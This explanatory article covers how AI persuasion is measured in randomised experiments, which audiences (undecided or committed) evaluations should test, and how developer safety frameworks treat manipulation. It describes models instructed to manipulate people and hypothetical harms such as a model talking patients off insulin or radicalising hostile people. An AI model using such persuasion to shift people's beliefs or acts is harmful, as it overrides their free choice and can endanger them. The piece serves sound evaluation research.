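# Measuring AI Persuasion on Undecided and Committed Audiences

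## How AI persuasion is tested, and on whom

AI persuasion testing measures whether a language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, can change what people believe or do. *Must Read* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 150 articles on computers and persuasion, uses the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe's definition of persuasion as a successful, intentional effort to influence someone's mental state through communication while that person remains free to choose. Success depends partly on what the listener already believed, so the same model can look strong with one set of participants and weak with another.

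### One experiment, step by step

In a typical test, a participant reads a statement online, such as "The government should build more nuclear power stations", and rates her agreement from 0 (completely disagree) to 100 (completely agree). Software then randomly assigns her to one of two groups. In the treatment group, she chats with a language model instructed to argue for the statement, and she can object or ask for evidence. In the control group, nobody tries to persuade her on the issue; she might discuss an unrelated subject or go straight to the next question. Participants in both groups then rate the same statement again.

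In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 76,977 UK adults across 707 political issues. The researchers chose in advance the stance each model had to argue and randomly assigned it one of eight persuasion strategies, including storytelling and supplying facts. Conversations could run from two to ten turns. Participants could leave after the second turn and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

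Random assignment lets a researcher attribute a change in opinion to the model. If participants chose whether to chat, the volunteers would probably be more curious about nuclear power, or less sure of their answer, than the people who declined, and any later gap between the groups might reflect only that difference. When software assigns participants at random, the groups start out alike on average in opinion, mood, reading habits and even traits nobody thought to measure. Some chance differences remain, but larger samples shrink them, and a confidence interval shows how large they could still be. The comparison also depends on people finishing the study. If irritated participants abandon the persuasive conversation while the control group completes its questions, the remaining groups are no longer alike.

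The treatment effect is the difference in average outcome between the two groups:

treatment effect = average final rating in the treatment group − average final rating in the control group

Here is an invented example with 500 people in each group.

| Group | Average rating before | Average rating after |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 48 | 57 |
| Control | 48 | 50 |

The treatment effect is 57 − 50 = 7 points on the 0 to 100 scale. A researcher who looked only at the treatment group would report a gain of nine points. Two of those points arose without any persuasion, since the control group also rose by two, perhaps because of a news story or because people answer a little differently the second time. If the groups had started at slightly different averages, the researcher could have used the first ratings to correct for the difference.

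Hackenburg and colleagues report effects in percentage points, but they measure movement on an agreement scale. An effect of seven points does not mean that 7% of people switched sides, because it could arise without anyone crossing the scale's midpoint.

Anthropic's *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), an early study by an AI developer, had people rate a claim from 1 to 7, read one written argument and rate the claim again. Randomised experiments with live, multi-turn conversation have since largely replaced this method. In one such experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues also had some participants read a 200-word message by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 instead of talking to it. The message moved opinion by 6.9 scale points relative to the control group, and conversation added another 3.6. The conversation's effect was therefore about 10.5 points compared with no persuasion but 3.6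 compared with a written message, so comparing published effects requires checking what each was measured against.

### Kinds of audience

An average effect of seven scale points could mean that every participant moved by seven, or that a third of them moved by 21 and the rest did not move. To distinguish these cases, researchers group participants by their answers from before the conversation and compute a treatment effect within each group. They cannot safely group participants by later answers, because the conversation may already have changed those answers.

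Undecided people have no settled preference between the options before the test. Researchers identify them in several ways, such as by a rating near 50 or an answer of "don't know". These methods do not select the same people, so a finding about "the undecided" is hard to interpret without knowing which method the researchers used. Committed people have a firm preference, whether for or against the position the model argues.

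Aligned participants lean towards the position the model is instructed to argue, and opposed participants lean against it. The labels therefore depend on the model's instructions as well as on the person. Someone who rates new nuclear stations at 80 is aligned when the model argues for them and opposed when it argues against them.

A swing audience consists of people whose choice could plausibly change and would affect the outcome. It overlaps with the undecided but excludes undecided voters in a constituency that one party always wins by 20,000 votes. It may well include a mild supporter in a marginal constituency who names a preference when asked but could still switch or stay at home.

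A single rating records the direction of an attitude (which side a person is on) and how extreme the answer is, but not the attitude's strength or certainty. Strength is the degree to which the attitude lasts, survives a challenge and guides what the person does. Certainty is how sure the person feels. Strong attitudes often come with certainty, but a person can feel quite sure of a view she formed five minutes ago and drop it by next week. The table shows five invented participants who are about to interact with a model that argues for new nuclear stations.

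| Rating before | The participant's own account | Audience type |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | "I've never really thought about it." | Undecided |
| 50 | "I've read both cases and want to keep the number we have." | Settled in the middle, so not undecided |
| 85 | "Sounds sensible, I suppose." | Aligned, not committed |
| 85 | "I've campaigned for this for years." | Aligned and committed |
| 8 | "You won't change my mind." | Opposed and committed |

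In a dataset that contains only ratings, two people who both answer 50 look identical, as do two who both answer 85. A researcher who classes everyone between 40 and 60 as undecided will mix people who have no view with people who hold a considered moderate one, and the two groups could easily react differently to an argument.

### Who runs the tests, and what they decide

University researchers mostly run these experiments to learn what makes a message persuasive. Governments use the results to judge how worried to be about elections and propaganda. Several AI developers publish safety frameworks, which are policies that tie dangerous capabilities to safeguards. If a framework covers persuasion, a test result can delay a model's release. Developers whose frameworks don't cover persuasion may still test for it, but their frameworks don't require them to act on the results.

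The first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, listed persuasion as a tracked risk alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, with a scale from "low" to "critical". OpenAI removed persuasion on 15 April 2025, and version 2 of the framework (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To be tracked, a capability must create a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate in its harm or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

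OpenAI says it removed persuasion because persuasion risks do not fit these criteria, and adds that many of them need society-level solutions. A slow shift in public opinion would be hard to fit into that definition of severity, though OpenAI chose the definition. The company also did not move persuasion to its Research Categories, which cover risks that need more study before it can track them and now include nuclear and radiological risks. It instead addresses persuasion through the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, and by banning the use of its products for political campaigning or lobbying and investigating misuse. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to have stopped treating persuasion as a core risk category. OpenAI says it still studies how persuasive its models are, but the framework sets no persuasion threshold and therefore specifies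 no test audience.

That version was still in use in September 2026. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had begun to rewrite the framework in August, after its model Astra neared a critical threshold for cyber capability. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* applied the existing framework to that model and linked to the April 2025 announcement. OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, human agency is one of the five values in the new text, and models should help users make their own decisions. That rule covers how a model should behave, but it doesn't measure how far a model could shift someone's views if instructed to try. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes new safety reviews before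 a model moves from research to internal use and then to release, with a heavy emphasis on sandboxing and monitoring.

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI's change, Google DeepMind (2025) went in the opposite direction and added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation to its own framework. Without further safeguards, a model that reaches such a level could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April, a model reaches the manipulation level if it can "systematically and substantially" change beliefs and behaviour in "identified high stakes contexts" over the course of interactions, to a degree that could reasonably cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google calls the level exploratory and warns that it may change substantially.

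Google assesses each new frontier model against this level before the model's first external release. If a model has reached the level, Google can release it only after an internal governance body accepts the remaining risk, based on a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the release is acceptable). Google was still assessing models under the framework in October 2026, when it published the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*.

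The manipulation level does not specify a number of scale points or an audience. "High stakes contexts" refers to subjects and situations. One team could test investment advice on people who have never bought a share and another on experienced investors, and both tests would fit the wording.

*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine Google studies with over 10,000 participants in the UK, the US and India. The researchers recorded each person's attitude, then randomly assigned them to a baseline without AI, a model not explicitly told to manipulate, or a model explicitly told to do so. Afterwards they measured the attitude again and used a task to test behaviour. The accompanying paper, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), covers public policy, finance and health, and separates efficacy (whether the model changes minds) from propensity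 (how often it uses manipulative tactics).

The models were least effective on health, and success in one domain did not predict success in another. This supports Google's decision to test each context separately. It also gives some reason to doubt that results from one audience will apply to another, though this is an inference because the studies compared domains. King suggests that future research could study conversations about deeply held personal beliefs, where users "might be more susceptible to influence". Most people would guess that firm views are harder to influence, and this disagreement matters to the debate over whether undecided people are the right ones to test.

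The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, is a voluntary code that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter lists harmful manipulation among four risks that signatories must assess for their most capable models. OpenAI signed it, so it must still consider manipulation in Europe despite the change to its own framework. The code comes closer than either company's document to specifying an audience, since it describes the danger as distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. These are groups a manipulator might target, but the code has no provision for recruiting test participants from them or for reporting results separately for undecided and committed people.

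The UK AI Security Institute is a government research body. Its influence comes from the evidence it produces, since it does not license models and has no persuasion threshold that developers must pass. Several of its researchers worked on the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, which recruited UK adults as paid crowd-workers. Participants' ratings from before the conversation are enough to separate those who were opposed from those who were aligned. To find the undecided, a researcher would also need to know how settled each person's view was.

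## Should undecided people be the ones tested?

Whether to test undecided people depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. Some evaluators want to rank models by persuasive ability, others to estimate how a model could affect an election, and others to detect harm to individuals. Each purpose has its own estimand, the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate, including the population and the comparison.

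### What the result is for

A developer that wants to know whether its new model is more persuasive than its old one needs to estimate the difference between the two models' treatment effects among people like the participants. That difference can be small. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that, in the 19-model study by Hackenburg and colleagues, a tenfold increase in a model's computing power added about 1.6 points to its effect. Detecting a gap of that size takes many participants, and admitting only undecided people makes recruitment slower and more expensive.

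For an election, the quantity to estimate is the percentage-point change in vote share among people who will vote, compared with the same election without the model. This population includes committed voters because their votes count the same as undecided voters' votes. The outcome also has to be a choice rather than a numerical rating, because voters choose between options on a ballot.

An evaluator looking for harm needs to know how many people a model leads into a damaging belief or act, which an average can hide. Suppose 1,000 people with diabetes rate the statement "I should keep taking my insulin", and talking to a model lowers ten of their ratings from 90 to 10 and leaves the rest unchanged. The average falls by only 0.8 points, which looks negligible, but ten people are now in danger. The evaluator should instead estimate the share of people at risk who make a harmful change, compared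 with similar people who didn't talk to the model. A test of undecided people would have missed all ten, because they held a firm view beforehand.

### The case for undecided people

The argument for testing only undecided people is mainly about elections, and it starts from the claim that people near the point of choice decide the outcome. In a hypothetical election, 1,000 voters choose between candidates A and B. Each gives a rating from 0 (certain to vote for B) to 100 (certain to vote for A), and everyone above 50 votes for A. A model then argues for A and raises every rating by four points, up to the maximum of 100.

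| Group | People | Ratings before | Ratings after | Switches to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents of A | 450 | 0 to 20 | 4 to 24 | 0 |
| Undecided | 100 | 40 to 60 | 44 to 64 | 20 |
| Supporters of A | 450 | 80 to 100 | 84 to 100 | 0 |

The undecided ratings are spread evenly across 20 points, with five people at each point. Those who start within four points below the midpoint cross it, so 4 × 5 = 20 people switch from B to A. This turns a tie at 500 votes each into a win for A by 520 to 480. The opponents moved much further in total (450 × 4 = 1,800 scale points, against 400 for the undecided), but even the opponent with the highest rating finishes at 24 and still votes for B.

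This result depends on everyone moving by the same amount. Suppose instead that one opponent in ten moves by 40 points and the other nine don't move at all. The average shift among opponents is still four points, but 45 opponents land between 40 and 60, and about 22 cross the midpoint, slightly more than in the undecided group. So the arithmetic is a reason to count switches, but it doesn't show that they will come from undecided people, and an evaluator has to test both groups to find out.

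Another premise is that campaigns seek out undecided voters, so a realistic test should do the same. Campaigns do look for people they can persuade. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, studied a door-knocking organisation that ran experiments during the 2016 US campaign to learn which voters its canvassers could persuade, and then redirected the canvassers to those voters, whether or not they called themselves undecided. Kalla and Broockman also cite research showing that campaigns increasingly concentrate on mobilising existing supporters. Concealed influence operations may reach a different audience again.

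The most intuitive premise for testing undecided people is that a committed voter who moves from 100 to 98 on a 0 to 100 scale of candidate support will still vote the same way. A referee raised this point when Nature reviewed a study by Lin and colleagues (2025). According to Vargiu and Nai, more than 2,300 Americans in the study exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election, and support for the favoured candidate rose by two to three points. The referee worried that people at the extremes were conceding a couple of points because doing so made no difference to them, and asked for a separate analysis of anyone who had crossed 50.

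Lin and colleagues agreed that movement at the extremes probably wouldn't affect votes, but they pointed to a second survey question, which asked whether participants would vote for Harris, Trump or a third party, or not vote, if the election were held that day. Compared with people who had talked to the pro-Trump model, those who had talked to the pro-Harris model were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose Harris and 2.2 points less likely to choose Trump. These figures compare two models arguing for opposing candidates, so if both had some effect, the figures overstate the effect of one model compared with no persuasion. In later experiments around the Canadian and Polish elections, vote choice moved by about ten percentage points among people who had not initially supported the candidate the model argued for.

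The reply accepts the referee's premise but weakens the case for excluding committed people. Someone who moves from 100 to 98 gives the same answer twice on a vote-choice question and adds nothing to the effect, so an evaluator can keep committed people in the sample without inflating the result. The Canadian and Polish figures also show that people who start outside a candidate's camp can change their answer, though "initial non-supporters" could include people with only a mild preference for someone else. All of these answers are stated intentions. Lin and colleagues explained the study to participants before election day so that it would not affect real votes.

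A small shift in a committed person's view could also be the start of a larger one. Someone who starts at 100 and drops two points in each conversation would cross the midpoint of 50 in the 26th, if the drops last and each conversation works as well as the one before. Neither condition is safe to assume. Still, a sustained campaign could contact the same person many times, and a single-conversation test measures the effect of only one contact.

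Even if all these premises held, testing only undecided people would make most sense if they were also easier to persuade. *Talking to the Converted or Reaching Out to the Uncommitted?*, a study of the 2005 British general election, suggests two reasons to expect this. Strong partisans should be less likely to change their vote than weak partisans and people with no party, and people with little interest in politics may need a campaign's information and stimulus to make up their minds. Whether undecided people are easier to persuade in practice still has to be tested.

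### The persuasion rate

A plain comparison of percentage points can mislead when one group contains more people left to convince than another. Economists often use the persuasion rate instead, which is the share of people not already choosing an option who are brought to choose it by the message. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, a review of research on consumers, voters, donors and investors, give this formula:

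persuasion rate = 100 × (yT − yC) / (eT − eC) × 1 / (1 − y0)

Here yT and yC are the shares of the treatment and control groups that choose the option, eT and eC are the shares of each group that received the message, and y0 is the share that would choose the option with no message at all. In a laboratory test, everyone in the treatment group usually receives the message and nobody in the control group does, so eT − eC equals 1. The control group's share can stand in for y0, which leaves a simpler version:

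persuasion rate = 100 × (yT − yC) / (1 − yC)

Suppose researchers ask undecided people which candidate they would vote for today, and 30% of the control group and 36% of the treatment group choose A. The persuasion rate divides that six-point gain by the 70% who would not have chosen A anyway, which gives 6 ÷ 70 = 8.6%. Among opponents, the share choosing A rises from 2% to 5%, so the rate is 3 ÷ 98 = 3.1%. The model has a larger effect on undecided people by either measure, but opponents can still supply more votes if there are more of them. With 100 undecided people and 450 opponents, as in the table above, the model gains 6 votes from the undecided and 13 or 14 from the opponents.

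The exposure term matters outside the laboratory because a very effective message can have a small overall effect if few people see it. DellaVigna and Gentzkow imagine a campaign that mails letters urging people to vote and raises turnout by one percentage point. If only 10% of the treatment group received a letter, and 80% of people would have voted anyway, the persuasion rate is 0.01 ÷ (0.1 × 0.2) = 50%. In a group of 1,000 people, 100 got a letter, 20 of them would not otherwise have voted, and 10 of those 20 did.

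The choice of measure can reverse which of two audiences appears more persuadable. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe an experiment in which a clothing retailer sent some customers 17 catalogues instead of 12 over eight months. The number of purchases rose by 14% among occasional customers and by 5% among frequent ones. But the persuasion rate, which DellaVigna and Gentzkow calculated from the share of customers who bought anything at all, was 7.0% for frequent customers and 4.3% for occasional ones. An evaluator who claims that undecided people are more persuadable should therefore say which measure they used.

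*Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* defines a causal persuasion rate as the probability that someone who would not have acted without the message acts after receiving it. It shows that the commonly used formula generally doesn't estimate this quantity and often overstates it. The formula also subtracts the people a message drives away from those it wins over, so if eight people in 100 switch to A and two others abandon A, it registers a gain of six. Publishing the underlying shares (30% and 36%, for instance) lets readers check the calculation and compare it with other studies.

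### The case against testing only undecided people

Undecided people may be few, and some of them won't vote. University of Exeter's *Undecided voters are less likely to cast their ballot, study shows* attributes their lower turnout partly to a growing number of parties and weaker party loyalties, which make choosing harder and lead more people to make no choice. If only half of the undecided group in the table voted, its 20 switches would fall to about ten.

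How many people count as undecided depends on the definition. *Marketing politics to voters*, a study of the 1992 British general election, reports that nearly a quarter of voters decided after the campaign began. That group was large enough to settle the result. A narrower definition, such as answering "don't know" in the final week, would include far fewer people.

Committed people can also decide an election by turning out to vote. If a supporter's rating stays at 95 but she decides to vote after all, her candidate gains a vote, and no attitude scale would detect the change. In the invented electorate, raising turnout among A's 450 supporters by two percentage points would add nine votes. A switch between candidates changes the margin by two votes, because it also takes one from the rival, so nine extra votes equal between four and five switches. The organisation that Kalla and Broockman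 studied raised turnout by nearly two percentage points in North Carolina in 2016. They estimate that the same canvassers would have produced fewer net votes by trying to persuade people. An evaluation can't detect this influence if it recruits only undecided people or omits a question about whether participants intend to vote.

Some harms involve committed people by definition. A model might take someone who already dislikes an ethnic minority and make him hate it, or convince an angry activist that violence is justified, without either person changing sides. King suggests that people may be easier to influence on deeply held beliefs. This is untested, but if true, it would make such cases more worrying.

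Older research on political campaigns gives some reason to take hardening seriously. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe two studies, published in 1944 and 1954, in which Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and their colleagues followed voters through US presidential campaigns. After months of intensive campaigning, most respondents were more convinced of their original views, and very few had switched party. Neither study randomly assigned people to campaign messages, so respondents may have sought out messages they already liked, or grown more certain because election day was approaching. Still, the studies show that counting only switches would have missed the main change in those voters' opinions.

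Undecided people can also be radicalised, and testing them would show whether a model can move someone from no view to an extreme one. But the test would miss shifts from a firm opinion to a dangerous one.

A ranking based on undecided people also may not hold for anyone else. Here is an invented example with two models.

| Model | Effect on undecided people | Effect on committed people | Average if 20% are undecided |
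|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 10 scale points | 3 scale points | 4.4 scale points |
| Model 2 | 7 scale points | 5 scale points | 5.4 scale points |

Model 1 is more persuasive than Model 2 among undecided people but less persuasive in the population as a whole. This could happen if Model 1 gave vivid introductions to a subject while Model 2 was better at answering specific objections. A developer that tested only undecided people would release Model 2, wrongly believing it was less persuasive.

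Some evidence suggests that undecided and committed people respond to different styles. In *Persuasion of the Undecided*, Longpré, Durmus and Cardie used records from Debate.org, a website where users debated and other users voted on who had convinced them. They separated voters who began in the middle from those who began on the opposing side, and trained statistical models to predict which debater would win each voter over. The best model for voters who began in the middle left out citations and swear words, among other features. The best model for opponents included those features but left out modal verbs and subjective language.

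Dropping the unhelpful features barely improved prediction accuracy, however, which rose from 69.0% to 69.2% for people in the middle and from 67.2% to 68.2% for opponents. The voters had also chosen which debates to read, so the differences may partly reflect those choices. Longpré and colleagues recommend studying undecided and decided audiences separately, which would require recruiting both.

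### Evidence from human campaigns

Research on political campaigns only partly supports the claim that undecided people are easier to persuade. According to Longpré and colleagues, Kosmidis and Xezonakis (2010) found that undecided voters were more susceptible to campaign persuasion than decided voters in the 2005 British general election, though the effect could still be small. *Marketing politics to voters*, however, describes late deciders as notoriously hard to influence because they know and care less about politics. They can evidently change their minds without being easy to influence, since in 1992 each of the three main parties won some of them over and lost a similar proportion, although the Liberal Democrats made a slight net gain.

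The largest body of experimental evidence comes from the United States. Kalla and Broockman combined 40 earlier field experiments on letters, phone calls, advertising and doorstep visits with nine studies of their own. In their own experiments, voters first completed a long online survey on many subjects, so that they wouldn't connect it with the campaign. Canvassers then visited and delivered either a political message or an unrelated one, and the voters later answered another survey. The unrelated message made the comparison fair, because everyone in both groups had opened the door.

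In the earlier experiments, campaign contact within two months of a general election had almost no effect on average. Kalla and Broockman's best guess was that it persuaded about one voter in 800, and they thought the evidence allowed for one in 175 at most. When they added their own studies and looked only at personal contact, the average effect was 0.6 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 1.7.

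They also checked whether independents, people who don't identify with either main party, were easier to persuade. They found no consistent effect among strict independents, and none when they included people who lean towards a party. This weakens the case for recruiting independents as a quick way to find persuadable people. It is weaker evidence against testing undecided people, because an independent may have settled on a candidate months ago, while a lifelong Republican may still be unsure whether to vote for the party's current candidate.

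Kalla and Broockman found two exceptions in general elections, one of which was early contact. In the 2016 Ohio Senate race, canvassing in late August and early September raised support for the Democrat by about six percentage points when measured immediately. The effect had disappeared by election day, and similar canvassing late in the campaign had no detectable effect. Television advertising for a governor's campaign in Texas also produced an initial gain, of about five points, that disappeared within a week.

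More voters are presumably undecided early in a campaign, so this pattern fits the idea that undecided people are easier to persuade. Kalla and Broockman prefer an explanation based on context. Close to election day, voters have already heard the arguments from every side and can rely on party labels, so another message adds little. Under either explanation, a voter who is easy to persuade in the spring may be hard to persuade in the autumn.

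The other exception involved unusual candidates and costly efforts to find the right voters. Before Oregon's 2008 Senate election, a group that supported abortion rights surveyed voters and wrote only to those who agreed with it. Many of them did not realise that the incumbent Republican senator didn't consistently share their view. The letters corrected that belief and moved votes by an estimated 3.9 percentage points. These voters stood out because they were wrong about a candidate's position on an issue they cared about, and such a voter could easily have called herself decided.

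In North Carolina, the canvassing organisation left leaflets attacking the Republican governor for supporting a law on transgender people's use of bathrooms. Black voters reacted favourably to the leaflets and white voters unfavourably. The organisation had not expected this and changed its target list as a result. In a short summary for campaigns, Kalla and Broockman (2017) report that choosing targets through early experiments, rather than by polls, experience and intuition, gained an extra 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race. They warn in the full article that the successes near election day could be statistical flukes. If the successes are real, the best way to find persuadable people may be to try persuading a broad sample and see who moves. A test restricted to people who say they are undecided would have excluded some of these people from the start.

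Campaigns are more persuasive when voters lack a party label to guide them. In ballot measures, where citizens vote directly on a policy, Kalla and Broockman estimate an average effect of 3.2 percentage points. One canvassing organisation raised support for a candidate by about 11 points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary, where every contender belonged to the same party, but achieved little near the 2016 general election. According to The New Republic's *Do Political Ads Even Work?*, the political scientist Lynn Vavreck and two co-authors studied television advertising from 2000 to 2018 and found small effects, which were significantly larger in lesser-known contests, such as elections to the House of Representatives, than at the top of the ballot. In an AI evaluation that uses an obscure policy question, most participants may therefore be easy to persuade, including those who gave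 a clear answer beforehand.

Other research suggests that audiences may not differ much. In *The small effects of political advertising are small*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck report 59 experiments they ran with 34,000 people during the 2016 presidential campaign. Participants watched one or two political advertisements or, in the control group, a car insurance advertisement. The political advertisements moved vote choice by an average of 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Responses were similar among Democrats, Republicans and independents, and in battleground and other states.

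The comparison of independents with partisans is imprecise. The estimated difference between independents and Republicans in advertising's effect on vote choice was 0.9 percentage points, with an uncertainty interval of roughly −3 to +5. Because the average effect was below one point, independents could be several times as persuadable as Republicans and this design would not reliably detect it. The results are still evidence against a large group of independents whom advertising easily sways. A later field experiment by Coppock, Green and Porter (2022), which used actual precinct results instead of survey answers, also found a small effect from online advertisements that received over 1.1 million impressions.

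Alexander Coppock, who led both studies, argues more generally in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2019) that persuasive information moves people in the same direction and by about the same amount, however far apart they began. In one of his examples, participants read a newspaper article by the Republican senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat income tax. Democrats and Republicans started more than a point apart on a seven-point scale in one sample and about two and a half points apart in another. In both samples, each party's supporters moved towards Paul's position by between half a point and a full point.

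Coppock acknowledges that the groups don't move by exactly equal amounts. He is more confident that backlash, where a message moves one group towards its position and another away from it, is rare. The unfavourable reaction among white voters in North Carolina may be an exception, but that leaflet concerned a candidate and a party, and Coppock limits his argument to information about policies. He also compares groups by traits such as party, age, education and race. None of these directly measures how settled someone's opinion is, so his evidence doesn't show whether undecided people move further.

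If everyone moved in parallel, some groups would still switch votes more than others. In the first table, everyone moved by four points (or as far as the scale allowed), but only the undecided changed their votes. Coppock's claim is therefore compatible with the view that people near the middle decide elections, but it removes one reason for testing only them. If everyone shifts by a similar amount, researchers can measure the shift in a broad sample and then work out how many voters are close enough to the middle for it to change their vote. They would need to test the different groups anyway if the shifts differed.

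All of this research concerns letters, advertisements, articles and brief doorstep visits by humans. Vargiu and Nai think AI persuasion operates on a different scale, and note that the models in Lin and colleagues' study were more persuasive with opponents than with existing supporters. The small effects of human campaigns therefore don't set an upper limit on the effect of a conversation with a model. The human research is more useful as a warning against assuming that people who call themselves undecided are the ones who will change their views.

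### Which audience suits which use

A broad sample is best for ranking models. Researchers should test every model on participants from the same pool and record which way each person leans, and how firmly, before the conversation, so that they can check whether the ranking changes between groups. If undecided people turn out to respond more strongly, a developer could reasonably use them for quick comparisons during training, because larger effects make differences between models easier to see. The developer should then describe the result as a ranking among undecided people and repeat the test on a wider audience before deciding how to release the model.

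To estimate an effect on an election, researchers need to test likely voters, including committed supporters of each side. They have good reason to recruit extra undecided people, since a normal sample may contain too few for a precise result, but they must then weight each group by its true share of voters. Suppose a study recruits 600 undecided and 600 committed voters and finds effects on vote choice of six percentage points and one percentage point. A simple average gives 3.5 points, but if undecided people make up 10% of those who will vote, the correct figure is 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5 percentage points. Researchers should also ask participants whether they intend to vote, so that the estimate can include supporters who decide to turn out and opponents who become discouraged and stay home.

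In studies of harm, the right participants depend on the type of harm. Undecided people are a sensible choice for testing whether a model can talk first-time investors into a fraudulent scheme or steer patients who haven't yet chosen a treatment. Researchers need participants who already hold hostile views to test whether a model can make hostile people more extreme, and they need safeguards that leave nobody worse off. They need people committed to a sound decision, such as taking insulin, to test whether a model can talk people out of it.

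## Identifying and recruiting undecided people

Researchers rely on indirect signs to identify undecided people because no survey question directly measures whether someone has a settled preference. These signs are a "don't know" answer, a rating near the middle of a scale, low stated certainty, a changed answer between surveys, or a prediction from voting history. Each sign misses some undecided people and wrongly includes some people who have made up their minds.

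### Five ways to classify someone as undecided

The simplest method is to ask people how they would vote and count everyone who answers "don't know" as undecided. But this group may include people who would rather not reveal their choice, never vote, or are hurrying through the survey, as well as people torn between two candidates. Debate.org, the website that Longpré and colleagues studied, gave users separate profile options for "undecided", "no opinion" and "not saying" on major issues. A survey that offers only "don't know" combines these three answers.

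The method also misses undecided people who name a candidate because they are expected to. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues asked US participants a vote-choice question that offered three reasons for not voting and "prefer not to say", but no "undecided" option.

Some people who say "don't know" lean towards one option. Political scientists call them leaners, and use the same word for people who describe themselves as independent but feel closer to one party. In the United States, leaners usually vote for the party they feel closer to. Longpré and colleagues cite Arcuri and colleagues (2008) and Friese and colleagues (2012), who found that implicit attitudes (automatic reactions that people may not report) predicted how self-described undecided voters voted.

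A researcher can find leaners with a follow-up question, such as "If you had to choose today, which way would you lean?" Someone with no preference may still name a candidate because the question asks for one, so removing every leaner would also remove some undecided people. It's safer to record the lean and report the results with and without leaners.

Counting people as undecided if they give a rating near 50 is easy, since most persuasion experiments already ask for a rating. But this method wrongly includes people with a considered moderate view and anyone who leaves an on-screen slider at its starting position. It also excludes voters who click 70 after a moment's thought and could click 40 tomorrow. The width of the band is arbitrary too. In an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, Lin and colleagues put everyone from 20 to 80 in a middle group,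 which contained 193 of the 501 participants. They called this group "non-extreme", which is more accurate than "undecided" because it includes people who rated the measure 25 and people who rated it 75.

Asking "How sure are you of your choice?" identifies a hesitant voter who scores 70. But some people call themselves unsure about everything and still vote the same way each time, so they would be wrongly counted as undecided. The question also misses people who feel sure of a view they could soon drop. Researchers have to choose a cut-off for "unsure", and people use certainty scales differently.

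Researchers can identify undecided people by whether their answers change between survey waves (repeated surveys of the same people). This uses what people did, which may be more reliable than how they say they feel. But some changes are noise. A person who moves from 49 to 52 crosses the midpoint without meaningfully changing her mind, and another may have clicked the wrong button. Someone else may have switched once, for good reasons, and now be firmly committed. The method also excludes people who answer "don't know" in both waves, who may be the most undecided.

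Repeated surveys also lose participants. When Lin and colleagues contacted their US participants again, an average of 41 days after the conversation, 16% did not take part. A researcher who surveys people twice before the test could lose a similar share, and those who return may be more interested in politics than those who don't.

Longpré and colleagues built a related measure from how often each Debate.org user had changed sides in other debates. Removing it from a statistical model based on users' characteristics lowered the model's accuracy by at most 0.03 percentage points. But the model predicted which side would win over a user who had changed position, not whether a user would change position, so the result doesn't rule out past switching as a sign of indecision.

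Voting history lets a researcher select people before asking them anything. In the United States, public records show whether someone voted and sometimes which party they registered with, but never whom they voted for. A statistical model can use these records to estimate who might switch. It will include irregular voters with firm views and miss loyal party voters who have doubts about this year's candidate. First-time voters have no history. These predictions are more useful for choosing whom to invite than for classifying people as undecided.

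For an election test, a sensible screening survey would offer "undecided" as an answer to the vote question, ask those who choose it which way they lean, and ask everyone else how likely they are to change their mind. The researcher could then count as undecided anyone who chooses "undecided" or says they could easily switch. Publishing the number of people in each category would let readers see how much the result depends on that definition.

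### What a rating of 50 means

A rating of 50 between two candidates is ambiguous even when the participant answers carefully. The main scale in the US experiment in *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* ran from 0 for strong support for Harris to 100 for strong support for Trump. In the peer review file, Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, two of Nature's referees, asked whether 50 meant equal support for both candidates, equal dislike of both or a lack of interest in either.

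| Feeling towards Harris (0 to 100) | Feeling towards Trump (0 to 100) | Rating between them | The voter's situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 50 | Likes both and is struggling to choose |
| 10 | 10 | 50 | Dislikes both and may vote for a third party or stay at home |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | Has little interest in either |

A model might win over one seemingly undecided voter with a single good reason to prefer its candidate. Another may already plan to reject both candidates, in which case she isn't undecided. A third may agree with whatever the model argues and then not vote.

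Lin and colleagues replied that a forced contrast gave the cleanest measure of the treatment effect and that the separate vote-choice question produced similar effects. Their reply addresses the referees' other concern, that the scale might inflate the result, but it doesn't establish what any individual meant by 50.

The ambiguity can also affect the conversation. In the ballot-measure experiment, Lin and colleagues' instructions to the model described a rating of 50 on psychedelic legalisation as "Indifferent". The model would therefore have received the same description of a participant torn between strong arguments on each side and one who didn't care. But participants also explained their views in their own words, which gave the model a chance to tell the two apart.

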